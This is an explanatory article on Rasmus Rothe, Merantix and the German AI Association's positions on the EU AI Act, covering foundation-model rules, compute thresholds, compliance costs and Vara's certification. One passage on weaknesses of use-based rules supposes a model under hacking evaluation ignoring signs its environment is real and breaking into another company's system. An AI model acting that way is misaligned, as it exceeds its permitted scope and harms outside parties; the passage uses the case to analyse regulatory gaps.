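# Rasmus Rothe on the EU AI Act and European AI Competitiveness

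## Who Rasmus Rothe is and what the AI Act regulates

Rasmus Rothe, born in 1989, is a computer scientist and investor in Berlin. He co-founded Merantix, a firm that starts and funds AI companies, and since November 2025 he has chaired the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), an industry body made up mostly of startups and smaller firms. In both roles he has commented on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in which his own businesses have a stake. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Rothe accepts that AI needs some regulation, but he thinks that too much of it too early will drive founders and investors away from fields such as healthcare, where he expects AI to do the most good.

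### From computer vision to Merantix

Rothe studied computer science at Oxford, Princeton and ETH Zurich. At 26, he finished a doctorate at ETH in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, according to *Dr. Rasmus Rothe*, a speaker biography from the Berlin conference Rise of AI.

His best-known research is on estimating a person's age from a photograph. In *DEX*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) trained neural networks on celebrity photographs with known dates from IMDb and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on faces labeled with ages guessed by people online. The system assigned a probability to each age from 0 to 100 and used the weighted average as its estimate. It won a competition with 115 registered teams, and its error was lower than the human reference score.

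The same group put the method on a public website, howhot.io, where visitors uploaded a photo of a face and got back an estimate of age, gender and attractiveness. It was trending on Twitter in January 2016, as DW reported in *#Howhot app decides your attractiveness quotient* (2016). Rothe's biographies credit this work with more than 150 million users, a figure that does not appear in the research papers. *Some like it hot* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2015) reports more than 50 million pictures in the first month, but the number of users may be lower because one visitor can upload many pictures.

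Rothe founded Merantix in 2016 with Adrian Locher, its chief executive. Krohn (2024), in *How to Found and Fund Your Own A.I. Startup*, lists four parts:

- a venture studio, which starts companies itself and supplies ideas, staff and first money;
- a venture capital fund, which buys shares in AI startups;
- Merantix Momentum, a consultancy that develops and runs AI for other businesses;
- the AI Campus, a shared office building in Berlin.

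Rothe is a general partner of the investment arm, Merantix Capital, so he helps run its funds. The firm had a $35 million fund in 2023 and closed a €103 million fund in June 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Merantix Capital closes a €103m fund to back early-stage European AI* (2026).

The campus is partly a policy venue. When Drapkin interviewed Rothe for *Inside Merantix, Europe's All-Encompassing AI Ecosystem* (2023), the campus had about 90 companies and 1,000 registered desks. Volkswagen's AI team, Amazon and investment firms had space there, and Merantix expected to hold 250 events that year, some of them on policy. Rothe said he wanted researchers, industry, investors and policymakers to share one coffee machine. By August 2025 the community had grown to 1,500 people, according to the *Digdeep Podcast* (2025) from MCML, a Munich research centre for machine learning.

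Rothe singled out Vara, a company from the studio that makes software for breast cancer screening, and told Drapkin that a third of Germany's screening centres used it. He also named Cambrium, which designs proteins to replace petrochemical materials, Deltia, which analyses work processes in factories, and Briink, which helps companies with sustainability reporting. The Org's directory profile, *Rasmus Rothe*, lists him as a board member at the last three and a board observer at Vara.

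### The German AI Association

Rothe was a founding member of the KI Bundesverband and served on its board for years. Its members elected him chair in November 2025 for a term that runs to 2028 (KI Bundesverband, 2025). Biographies that still describe him as a board member are out of date.

On 31 May 2026 the association had 635 members, 569 of them companies or other organisations and the rest individuals, according to its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Membership fees are its main source of money. It reported spending between €70,001 and €80,000 on lobbying in 2025, with the equivalent of one full-time employee. For 2023 it had reported spending at most €10,000 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2024). Rothe is one of seven people the association names as lobbying on its behalf.

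The association asks for a lean application of the AI Act in Germany, with clear responsibilities among the authorities, no double regulation, and no approval procedures that slow small companies down.

Under Rothe, the KI Bundesverband has also begun admitting large companies, provided they have an AI department of at least ten full-time staff. The first to join included the engine maker Deutz and the coffee and retail company Tchibo, according to the association's announcement, *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026). Such companies mostly buy AI or build it for their own use, so the association now represents users of AI as well as the startups that sell it.

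Robert Kilian, a lawyer, is the board member responsible for regulation and finance and heads the association's policy working group. He lectures on AI regulation at Humboldt University in Berlin and was general counsel of the online bank N26. In March 2025 he was chief executive of CertifAI, which tests AI systems. By November the association described him as chief legal officer of Noxtua, a Berlin company that sells AI for legal work, and as the founder of an AI testing firm. He also speaks for the association in parliament. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Kilian, 2026) is the association's written evidence to a Bundestag committee on the bill that applies the AI Act in Germany.

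### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. The higher the risk, the stricter the rules, as the University of Vienna puts it in *Christiane Wendehorst gives interview on the AI Act* (2024). The Act places few or no requirements on most everyday software that contains AI.

Article 5 bans a short list of practices. For example, a company may not build a face recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to read its employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In his 2023 interview, Rothe agreed that the law should forbid some things, and gave election manipulation and the misuse of personal data as examples. The final Act instead lists systems meant to influence voters as high-risk, and an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, still largely governs personal data.

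The argument over cost is mainly about high-risk systems. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or part of one, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. It also counts if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing or migration control. A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt if it only performs a narrow preparatory task and does not profile people.

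Before a company sells a high-risk system, it has to set up a risk management process, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It also has to show that the system is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. For most purposes in Annex III, the company may assess its own compliance. For medical devices, the outside body that would check them anyway does the assessment. These duties are the last in the Act's timetable to take effect, and the EU has postponed them.

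Transparency duties are much lighter. A chatbot's maker must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and companies that generate synthetic images, sound or text must mark the output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose it.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their products. In 2023, when lawmakers mostly called them foundation models, a dispute over whether to regulate them at all nearly held up the law. Rothe's association favored regulating uses instead. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues counted 25 requirements for these models in the final text. Most require the developer to give information to authorities or to companies that build on the model. Only one requires the developer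 to publish something, a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models get a partial exemption.

The Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. These developers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. By default, a model falls into this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. In August 2024 Bommasani and colleagues counted eight models from seven developers above that threshold, and Mistral was the only European developer. A developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

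The Act's duties also differ between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its own work. When a screening centre uses Vara's software, Vara is the provider and the centre is the deployer. The provider has most of the duties, but the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its performance and keep its logs. A deployer can become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or changes it substantially.

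A startup that builds a product on somebody else's model is normally the provider of a system, not of the model. Most of Merantix's companies seem to be in this position. In 2023 Rothe predicted that a big company would one day run 50 different AI tools, each built for one department. If that happened, Europe would have many small providers of systems and very few providers of large models.

### What each man stands to gain or lose

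Rothe makes money when young AI companies grow and find investors, so strict or unclear rules for high-risk systems cost him directly. Vara's product very probably counts as high-risk, because medical-device law already covers software that helps to diagnose cancer. Deltia's could too, if a factory used it to evaluate individual workers. A young company with a high-risk product has to pay for documentation and assessment before it has much revenue, and its investors wait longer for a return. Rothe's statement that uncertainty is bad for investors therefore applies to him as well.

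Some rules help Rothe. If a developer has to tell customers what its model can and cannot do, startups building on that model have less to find out for themselves. Approval under a known standard may also make hospitals more willing to buy a product.

Rothe also has a stake in policies other than the AI Act. The association asks the government for an "AI voucher", a subsidy that would make it less risky for established companies, especially mid-sized ones, to try AI from German suppliers. Merantix Momentum sells AI projects to small and medium-sized businesses. The association also wants incentives for institutional investors to put more money into venture capital, and Merantix Capital raises its funds from such investors.

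Kilian's testing business gives him a financial interest opposed to Rothe's. A company that tests AI earns more when the law requires other companies to prove that their systems are accurate and safe, and it loses business when lawmakers narrow or postpone those duties. Many providers are allowed to assess themselves, which limits this effect, but even they need test results for their files. Kilian's job at Noxtua brings his interests closer to Rothe's, because Noxtua is itself an AI provider.

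In March 2025, Rothe and Kilian wrote together that European tech regulation had been "far too onerous". This claim served Rothe's business interest but went partly against that of Kilian, who then headed CertifAI. That counts a little in the claim's favour, but it doesn't replace figures on what compliance costs, and neither man is a neutral source for those. Their article disclosed both men's business roles at the foot of the page.

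The other board members have their own business interests. Andreas Blattmann co-founded Black Forest Labs, which develops foundation models. Annika von Mutius runs Empion, a human resources software startup whose work is close to the hiring uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The association's positions are therefore compromises among several kinds of company and can't simply be read as Rothe's opinion.

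### Rothe's public statements

Rothe has said little in public about the AI Act for someone in his position. These are the main items, by date:

- **28 June 2023, interview.** Rothe told Drapkin that regulation makes sense in principle and works best when it is specific to a use. He warned that too much of it in the short term would stop people building in high-risk areas, which he also considers the most rewarding.
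- **30 June 2023, podcast.** He spent 25 minutes on ETH Zurich's *The dawn of democracy for artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2023). According to the programme notes he called AI neither good nor bad in itself, and the conversation covered the need for government spending and regulation in Europe.
- **23 January 2024, podcast.** With Krohn he discussed how to found an AI company, raise money for it and defend it against competitors. The AI Act is not among the topics listed.
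- **11 March 2025, opinion piece.** Kilian and Rothe (2025), in *Trump is a gift to European AI*, argued that Europe can compete in AI, and that in practice the Act leaves 80–90% of enterprises unaffected.
- **1 August 2025, podcast in German.** The summary from MCML covers the growth of Merantix and the case for combining AI with knowledge of particular industries.
- **28 November 2025, press release.** On his election as chair he said that ties between German industry and AI companies would decide whether Europe can produce new global champions.
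- **15 June 2026, press release.** Welcoming the association's first large corporate members, he called the consistent use of AI in industry the key to a strong German economy.

Only two of these deal with regulation at any length in his own words, and both are limited evidence of what he thinks of the law. The 2023 interview took place about six months before negotiators agreed on the Act, so it concerns a draft. The 2025 article discusses the final law, but he wrote it with Kilian, and nothing in it separates their views. His German statements add very little, since neither press release quotes him on the AI Act. Rothe is not known to have gone through the final Act in a text of his own and said which of its duties he would keep.

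## Rothe and his association on regulating uses rather than models

Rothe explained his view of AI risk most fully in June 2023, when he told Drapkin that "nobody's against regulation". In Drapkin's paraphrase, Rothe's main concern was how people apply AI, so he preferred rules for specific uses.

Rothe wanted the law to forbid two practices, election manipulation and misuse of personal data. Regulating uses suits election manipulation, since people do it with a finished system. It suits misuse of personal data less well, because a developer can misuse data while training a model, before anyone has decided what the model is for.

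Rothe also wanted to hold AI to the same standards as people, "not double standards". He said ChatGPT might not give perfect answers but was pretty good at most tasks, and users could choose where to use it and how much to trust the result. Applying the same standards works well for a product like Vara's. Rothe said the company's data showed that a radiologist with AI can outperform a radiologist alone on many tasks, and a hospital can check such a claim by counting missed cancers and false alarms. The same standards are harder to apply to a general model. One fault in the model can appear in thousands of products at once, unlike a single employee's mistakes, and users can only decide how far to trust the model if they know how it fails.

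### Extinction, loss of control and a pause

Rothe seems to have said nothing in public about human extinction, loss of control over AI or a pause in its development. He did not raise these subjects with Drapkin, and the published descriptions of his podcasts with ETH Zurich and Krohn don't mention them. But those descriptions are short, and he may have discussed such risks in either podcast. ETH's description lists the "pitfalls of AI" as a subject, and the conversation with Krohn included nearly 16 minutes on regulation.

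Rothe came closest to the question of a pause in his 2025 article with Kilian. They wrote that US Vice-President JD Vance "had a point" when he warned that restricting AI's development would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. They also wanted Europe to play to win in what they called the AI arms race. Rothe would therefore probably oppose a pause. But the article is about competitiveness, and they did not discuss the dangers that lead others to propose one.

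### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 followed the approach Rothe prefers. It regulated AI systems by purpose, and a company that supplied the underlying model only had to cooperate with the company that built the system. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the deal lawmakers later reached, the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, such as image or text classifiers.

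The member states agreed their own version in the Council in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. They extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, but a developer could avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. Under its text, every developer of a foundation model would have to identify and reduce foreseeable dangers to people's health, safety and basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers would have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to design them not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

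On the day of the vote, Rothe's association, the KI Bundesverband (2023), objected in a press release that Parliament was treating foundation models as if each were a high-risk application. Daniel Abbou, its managing director, said that the compliance costs and liability risks would endanger European models and give large American companies a further advantage. The association instead proposed a general duty to label AI-generated content, though it accepted strict rules for some uses, such as critical infrastructure.

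Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a common text in negotiations known as the trilogue. By autumn, Parliament and Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, favored stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. These rules included red-teaming before release, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and outside audits afterwards.

The talks stalled on 10 November. Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules of this kind and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), attributed their position to pressure from two model developers, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. Bareis also objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept to the codes or punish them if they didn't. The Commission put forward a compromise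 with two tiers of duties, and the Council remained divided.

### The association's statement of 30 November

The German AI Association published its position, *current debate about Foundation Model regulation in the EU AI Act* (2023), six days before the last scheduled round of talks. The paper is more careful than the June press release. The association now called the Act important legislation overall and wanted a deal by the end of the year, but not if the text was unclear. It complained that negotiators had still not agreed on what they meant by "model" and "system", or by "developer" and "provider".

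The association sided with the three governments on the main question. It wanted the Act to focus on high-risk applications, and therefore on the companies that adapt models for them. It saw the Act as product safety regulation, as the Commission had originally designed it, and feared that heavier duties on models would impose prohibitive costs on European developers or force them to reveal trade secrets.

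The association also opposed sorting models into tiers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It called this method impractical and inflexible, and doubted that anyone had found a criterion clear and durable enough to identify the models that pose "systemic risk".

The association would accept a "clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for an equally well-defined set of model developers. This is the weakest part of the statement, because the association did not write the list or say how lawmakers should choose the developers once they dropped compute as the criterion.

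The association was much more definite about documentation. Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool on a model it has bought. The company has to show that the tool treats applicants fairly, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or where the model tends to fail. It must then pay for its own tests, and it may still be liable for faults it had no way to find. The association expected many such companies to give up on the technology. It thought European model developers would suffer too, because customers would move to the few suppliers rich enough to promise to cover their legal claims.

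The association's last demand was to keep the Act out of areas that other laws already cover. It argued that a 2019 EU directive was sufficient for copyright, and that medical device law could deal with AI in that field better than the Act. An expert at a Science Media Center (2024) press briefing gave the point about medical devices some independent support, saying that lawmakers had added the finished Act to existing rules for medical devices, banking and insurance without integrating the two properly, and that the duplication created needless bureaucracy.

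The association therefore differed from Germany, France and Italy on one important point. It wanted model developers to share the burden of compliance, and it supported the spirit of the Commission's compromise in obliging them to inform the companies that build on their models. The gap was fairly small, since the three governments also wanted developers to disclose some information. But they preferred a code of conduct, which startups can't rely on as they can on a legal duty. The association's membership helps explain the difference, since it included a few developers of foundation models and many small companies that use them.

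Rothe did not sign the statement, and it does not mention him. He was on the board at the time, but Abbou and Jörg Bienert, then its president, spoke for the association on the Act in 2023 and early 2024. Rothe does not appear to have commented on the dispute. His preference for use-specific rules agrees with the association's focus on applications, but he had not told Drapkin anything about compute thresholds or what model developers owe their customers. Better documentation would help most of Merantix's companies, which gives him a reason to want it but doesn't show that he asked for it.

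### The case for regulating models

Critics of the use-based approach argued that a model can be dangerous before anyone chooses a use for it. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, gives the example of a model that can provide instructions for making malware or weapons, or for spreading pathogens. Rules for hospitals and employers do little to address this risk, because a criminal who wants such instructions will not register as the deployer of a high-risk system. The developer is therefore the only law-abiding party able to prevent the harm.

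The institute also rejected the claim that regulators never deal with components at this level. Companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so the models are already products. Although the company that builds an application can reduce errors, it can't undo the model developer's choices about data and design. Biased training data makes discriminatory results more likely in every product built on the model.

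Small companies are badly placed to deal with this. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, pointed out that without duties on model developers, startups would have to fix flaws built into the model, and that some would be unable to. They can't easily negotiate for help either. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies foundation models, noted that model developers often have more bargaining power in contracts, and called it "myopic" to place every burden on the companies downstream. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which according to the Future of Life Institute spoke for 45,000 enterprises, also wanted requirements for foundation models. Small businesses therefore did not all share the German AI Association's view that lawmakers should keep their focus on applications.

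The association's worry about costs was also open to challenge. Stanford CRFM proposed requiring every commercial developer to publish a report covering 16 items, and estimated how much each would cost beyond what developers already do. It rated the added cost as minimal for 13 of them, including the size of the model, the computing power used and the results of evaluations. Only three involved "some cost": the sources of the training data, a summary of that data, and a list of risks with the steps taken against them. These informal estimates left out the cost of lawyers. The centre could not confidently estimate the cost of the stricter duties it wanted for high-impact models, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model. The expert at the Science Media Center briefing similarly said that startups developing top-level models can typically afford compliance,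 because development itself is so expensive, but that smaller businesses struggle.

Tiers can also protect startups. In an interview with Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, Daniel Privitera, head of the AI research centre KIRA, argued for limiting strict rules to the strongest models. Mozilla wanted to go further and let small companies and nonprofits with advanced open-source models apply for exemptions from some duties. This kind of approach would address much of the association's concern about young European developers.

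These arguments are strong objections to the three governments' plan. They are weaker objections to the association's position, because the association had already conceded that developers must document their models. The association and its critics still disagreed about testing. If a developer has never checked whether its model helps people make weapons, its documentation will contain nothing on the subject. The association's statement does not demand such checks. Its critics wanted the law to require them, at least for the most capable models.

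### The outcome

On 7 December 2023 the legal scholar Philipp Hacker told another Science Media Center (2023) briefing that negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models. They reached a political agreement on the whole Act the next day, with basic duties for every general-purpose model and extra ones for models that pose systemic risk. The association got part of what it had asked for:

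| The association's request | The result in the Act |
|---|---|
| Focus on applications | High-risk rules still follow the use, but a separate chapter covers models |
| No tiers based on compute | Extra duties, by default, above 10^25 operations |
| A short list of minimum duties | Technical documentation, information for downstream companies, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
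| Documentation for downstream companies | Granted |
| No overlap with copyright law | Developers need a copyright policy and must publish the training summary |
| No overlap with medical device law | Many AI medical devices come under both laws |

The AI Act kept the codes that Germany, France and Italy had wanted but gave them a different role. A developer can use an approved code of practice to show that it complies with the duties the code covers, which are binding and took effect in August 2025.

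Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. A developer estimates a model's total by multiplying the operations its computers perform each second by the seconds they spend on training. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach 10^25 in about 29 days. The method's main practical advantage is that a developer can do this calculation before the model has any users. Stanford CRFM had preferred to measure a model's impact, for instance by counting the people and products that depend on it, but this can only be done after release.

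The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter category, based on factors such as benchmark results or the number of users, and it can change the threshold itself.

In January 2024, the KI Bundesverband warned in *Veröffentlichung des finalen Textes des AI Act* (2024) that the sections on high-risk uses and generative AI amounted in places to blanket regulation of a technology. By March it was calling the Act a compromise with acceptable elements, but its *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024) still lists the criteria for general-purpose AI among its criticisms.

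*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* responds to the charge of blanket regulation. It argues that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use, so a risk-based law can cover them without changing its principle. The extra rules also apply to only a few developers, while everyone who builds on their models benefits. But the paper also identifies an odd gap. A company that builds on a narrow model, such as one that only reads X-rays, has no matching right to documentation and must negotiate for it by contract, even though narrow models can have biased data too.

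### Weaknesses in both approaches

The association had good reason to doubt the compute threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted that the threshold would lose its value over time, because smaller models trained on more and better data were already beginning to outperform larger ones.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability from 10^25 operations to 10^24, a developer can build a model with that ability that the presumption doesn't cover. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it individually, or keep lowering the threshold. This is a good argument for judging models by testing what they can do, but a much weaker one for having no stricter category at all, which is what the association wanted in 2023.

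Rules that apply only to uses also have a weakness. A developer might, for example, test a model's hacking skills and tell the model that it is in a simulation, when a configuration mistake has connected the test to the internet. The model might then disregard signs that its surroundings are real and break into another company's system.

No customer has chosen a high-risk use at that point, so rules for such uses would not help. Someone who shares Rothe's view could answer that the fault lies in the test setup, and that regulators could write rules for security testing as a use. Those rules would deal with the faulty connection but not with the model's recklessness, which could reappear in any product that lets the model act on a computer. The AI Act's rules for models may not cover such an incident either. Article 2 exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes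 place in real-world conditions, and lawyers could argue about whether a simulation that reaches the internet by mistake counts as real-world testing.

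## What the AI Act costs startups

When Rothe warned Drapkin in June 2023 against regulating too much too soon, he was thinking of high-risk fields. His argument had four steps:

1. The fields that lawmakers call high-risk, such as healthcare and mobility, are often the ones where AI could do the most good.
2. Too much regulation in the short term leaves companies in these fields unsure what they will have to do.
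3. Uncertainty puts off investors and talented people.
4. Founders therefore build nothing, or build in areas "that aren't impactful".

Rothe concluded that Europe should encourage people to work in high-risk fields.

The first step is plausible, because a product that can harm a patient by missing a cancer can also save one by finding it. But the risk of a missed cancer is also why patients want somebody to check the product.

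The second step does not distinguish strict rules from unclear ones. A company can budget for a strict rule if it knows what the rule requires. Better guidance can address uncertainty, but if strictness is the problem, the remedy is fewer duties. Rothe told Drapkin that regulation "creates clear guidelines", so he did not think that all regulation adds to uncertainty.

The last step is a prediction, and Rothe gave no figures for it. Testing it would require comparing investment in high-risk fields with investment elsewhere, before and after the law. Even then, companies that were never founded because of the law would be hard to count.

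### Vara under two laws

Vara, the breast cancer screening company built at Merantix, shows what the rules mean for one product, software that reads mammograms. In October 2025 Vara (2025) announced a certificate that allows the software to act as an independent second reader. In September 2026 it announced a second certificate, for "autonomous triage". The software is now allowed to report a clearly normal scan without a radiologist looking at it, while at least one radiologist reads every other scan, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

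Vara is certified for triage in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. It therefore needed approval from an outside assessor, known in EU law as a notified body.

The same requirement makes Vara's software high-risk under the AI Act. Much of the work under the two laws overlaps, because medical device law already requires risk management, a quality system and technical documentation. Vara can extend its existing files to cover the AI Act. The extra work mostly concerns problems specific to AI. For example, Vara would have to check whether its training data represents the women it screens and the machines screening centres use.

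Human oversight may be the hardest duty to interpret, because autonomous triage removes the radiologist from normal cases. Vara's monitoring system tracks daily performance and equipment changes at each site, and sets the site's operating point, which determines how readily the software calls a scan normal. Vara could argue that people oversee the software through this system, but an assessor would have to decide whether that is enough.

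Such checks are reasonable because evidence that software works well in one role does not show that it is safe in another. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* pointed out that Vara's headline study had tested a different mode from the one now certified.

Vara still doesn't know exactly what the AI Act will require of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties for products like Vara's to 2 August 2028. It also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which of these duties it will limit because laws such as the Medical Device Regulation already give equal protection. Vara may therefore have only a year to prepare after it learns what it must do.

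The amendment lets notified bodies approved under medical device law assess high-risk AI for 18 months, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. After that, Vara's notified body will apparently need a separate designation under the AI Act, and a shortage of designated bodies could delay new products.

Device makers wanted a simpler arrangement, and MedTech Europe's *reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued for putting the AI requirements into medical device law itself. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) noted that the Commission had separately proposed a change in this direction. But the amending law made this change only for machinery. According to its preamble, the AI Act adds to product safety law without duplicating it, because the Act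 covers dangers such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

Vara can keep selling, without new certification, any version of its software that it has lawfully sold before the duties begin, until it significantly changes that version's design. This exemption helps a company with a finished product, but it also gives the company a reason to put off improvements.

Vara's record shows that strict regulation doesn't always keep startups out, which counts against the strongest version of Rothe's argument. The company entered a strictly regulated field and now serves 40% of Germany's national screening programme, according to Femtech Insider, although The Next Web found that Vara's market-share figures differ between documents. But Vara did this under medical device law, before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, and its success doesn't show how many other companies gave up.

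### The claim that most enterprises are unaffected

In March 2025 Kilian and Rothe wrote that in practice the Act "does not affect 80-90% of enterprises". They reasoned that some enterprises have no software that meets the Act's definition of an AI system, while others have AI that is not high-risk and so "need to follow only transparency obligations". They cited no source for the figure.

Kilian and Rothe's 80–90% claim depends on which enterprises they counted. Only about one in five EU businesses uses AI, according to Eurostat figures in ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026). If they meant all enterprises, most of the 80–90% are unaffected because they don't use AI, and the other 10–20% would equal in number at least half of the businesses that do. If they meant only businesses that use AI, the claim is much more interesting, but it needs evidence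 on how many of those businesses have high-risk systems.

Neither version contains much information about startups that build AI. A fund that looks for healthcare companies, as Merantix does, will have more high-risk products than the average business.

"Does not affect" is also too strong. Besides the duties of general-purpose model developers, several others apply outside the high-risk class:

- **Transparency.** Kilian and Rothe mention these obligations themselves.
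- **AI literacy.** Since February 2025, every provider and deployer has had to see to it that its staff understand the AI they work with. The German AI Association (2026) later complained that this covered even the smallest firms.
- **Claiming an exemption.** If a company's system has a purpose on the high-risk list but poses no significant risk, the company must document why and register the system in an EU database.

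A company also has to find out which rules apply to it, and may need to pay a lawyer even if none do. Kilian and Rothe's claim would have been easier to defend if they had written that most enterprises escape the Act's most expensive duties.

They gave credit risk as an example. They wrote that, according to Commission guidance, the Act's definition of AI does not cover linear and logistic regression, two older statistical methods that lenders widely use to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Yet credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, as Kilian himself had told the Bundestag in *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024).

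These statements are compatible, because a system that isn't AI under the Act can't be high-risk AI. If Kilian and Rothe read the guidance correctly, a bank that uses logistic regression avoids the high-risk rules, while a bank that makes the same decision with a neural network must follow them. That helps banks with older models but not a startup selling a newer method. It also fits poorly with Rothe's preference for regulating uses, since both banks use their software for the same purpose.

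In the same article, Kilian and Rothe called European tech regulation "far too onerous". This can be true even if the Act doesn't affect most enterprises, because a law can be very expensive for the few companies it covers. They were also describing a decade of regulation, most recently the AI Act. But they wrote that this regulation had badly hurt the EU's productivity, and the Act can't have contributed much to that by March 2025, when its high-risk duties were still more than a year from taking effect.

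In 2023 Rothe feared that people would not build applications in high-risk areas, but in a 2025 article he and Kilian wrote that regulation "does not stop the best entrepreneurs". He may have meant that exceptional founders carry on while others give up. But he and Kilian were also inviting American founders and investors to Europe, which gave them a reason to make the law sound like less of an obstacle.

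### Estimates of the cost

The best-known figure comes from a study by Rothe's own association and General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, which found that compliance could cost startups €200,000 a year and take more than 12 months to put in place. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025) reported on the study in the same month as Rothe's article with Kilian.

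A cost of €200,000 a year is 10% of the funding of a startup that has raised €2 million, but 1% for one that has raised €20 million. The figure therefore supports Rothe's concern about very young companies more than any general claim about European AI.

The estimate is also difficult to interpret. Sifted does not say how many startups took part, how they arrived at the amount, or who paid for the study. Both organisations behind the study gain from lighter rules. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so any figure for their cost had to be a forecast. It is unclear whether the estimate covers all AI startups or only those with high-risk products. If it covers all of them, it contradicts the claim that the Act hardly affects most companies.

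Kilian, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and J. Costas wrote *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview study that the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published in 2025. The German AI Association quotes two of the companies interviewed, without naming them. A mid-sized industrial AI company reported spending "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" without improving its product. A small legal technology company said the relevant rules ran to about a thousand pages, more than it could study properly.

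Interviews like these are useful for finding where companies get stuck, but they can't establish how common the problem is, although the association called the two cases "representative, not exceptional". Kilian's role in the study also matters because he sits on the association's board and has a testing business.

The association also cites a Commission forecast that simplification would save up to €1 billion a year in administrative costs, or about €5 billion by 2029. The Commission made this forecast to support its own proposal. The figure is a total for the economy, so it can't show what a typical startup pays.

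None of this evidence establishes an average cost, but there is a better case that compliance is harder for small companies than for large ones. Philip Meissner, a management professor at ESCP Business School, argued that a huge company can hire ten lawyers to deal with regulation, while a small one struggles. Meissner gave no data, but a company with ten customers has to write much the same technical documentation as one with a thousand.

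### The dispute over a delay

In May 2025 the legal news service MLex reported that the Commission was considering pausing enforcement of the Act and amending it to make it simpler. In Sifted's *EU could pause AI Act rollout amid industry backlash* (2025), Rothe said that uncertainty was "the big issue" and would cost founders time and money. But he also thought founders would welcome the signal that legislators were finally putting innovation ahead of regulation, and that the prospect of a weaker Act added to this.

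Kilian gave a more practical reason for a pause. He said the tools and guidelines companies needed to comply with the Act, especially technical standards, were not ready. A standard turns a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into specific tests a company can carry out.

Marianne Tordeux-Bitker of France Digitale, which lobbies for French startups and investors, disagreed. Businesses had spent more than a year adapting to the law, and she called reopening it "completely contemptuous of businesses". A company that had already paid for compliance would lose part of its advantage over one that had waited.

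Her objection is a serious problem for Rothe because it starts from his own premise. If uncertainty drives investors away, so will talk of rewriting a finished law. Kai Zenner, who helped negotiate the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, was sympathetic to another year's delay but thought that reopening the debate over the Act itself would be "really toxic" for smaller companies. Kilian's argument supports a delay of this kind, but Rothe goes further and welcomes a watered-down Act.

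Other startups soon asked openly for a pause. In June 2025, Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, wrote a letter that drew close to 30 supporters, including leaders of Lovable, Synthesia and Legora. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) does not name Rothe among the signatories. In July, 45 business leaders signed a second letter asking for a two-year delay. Rothe is not known to have signed that letter either.

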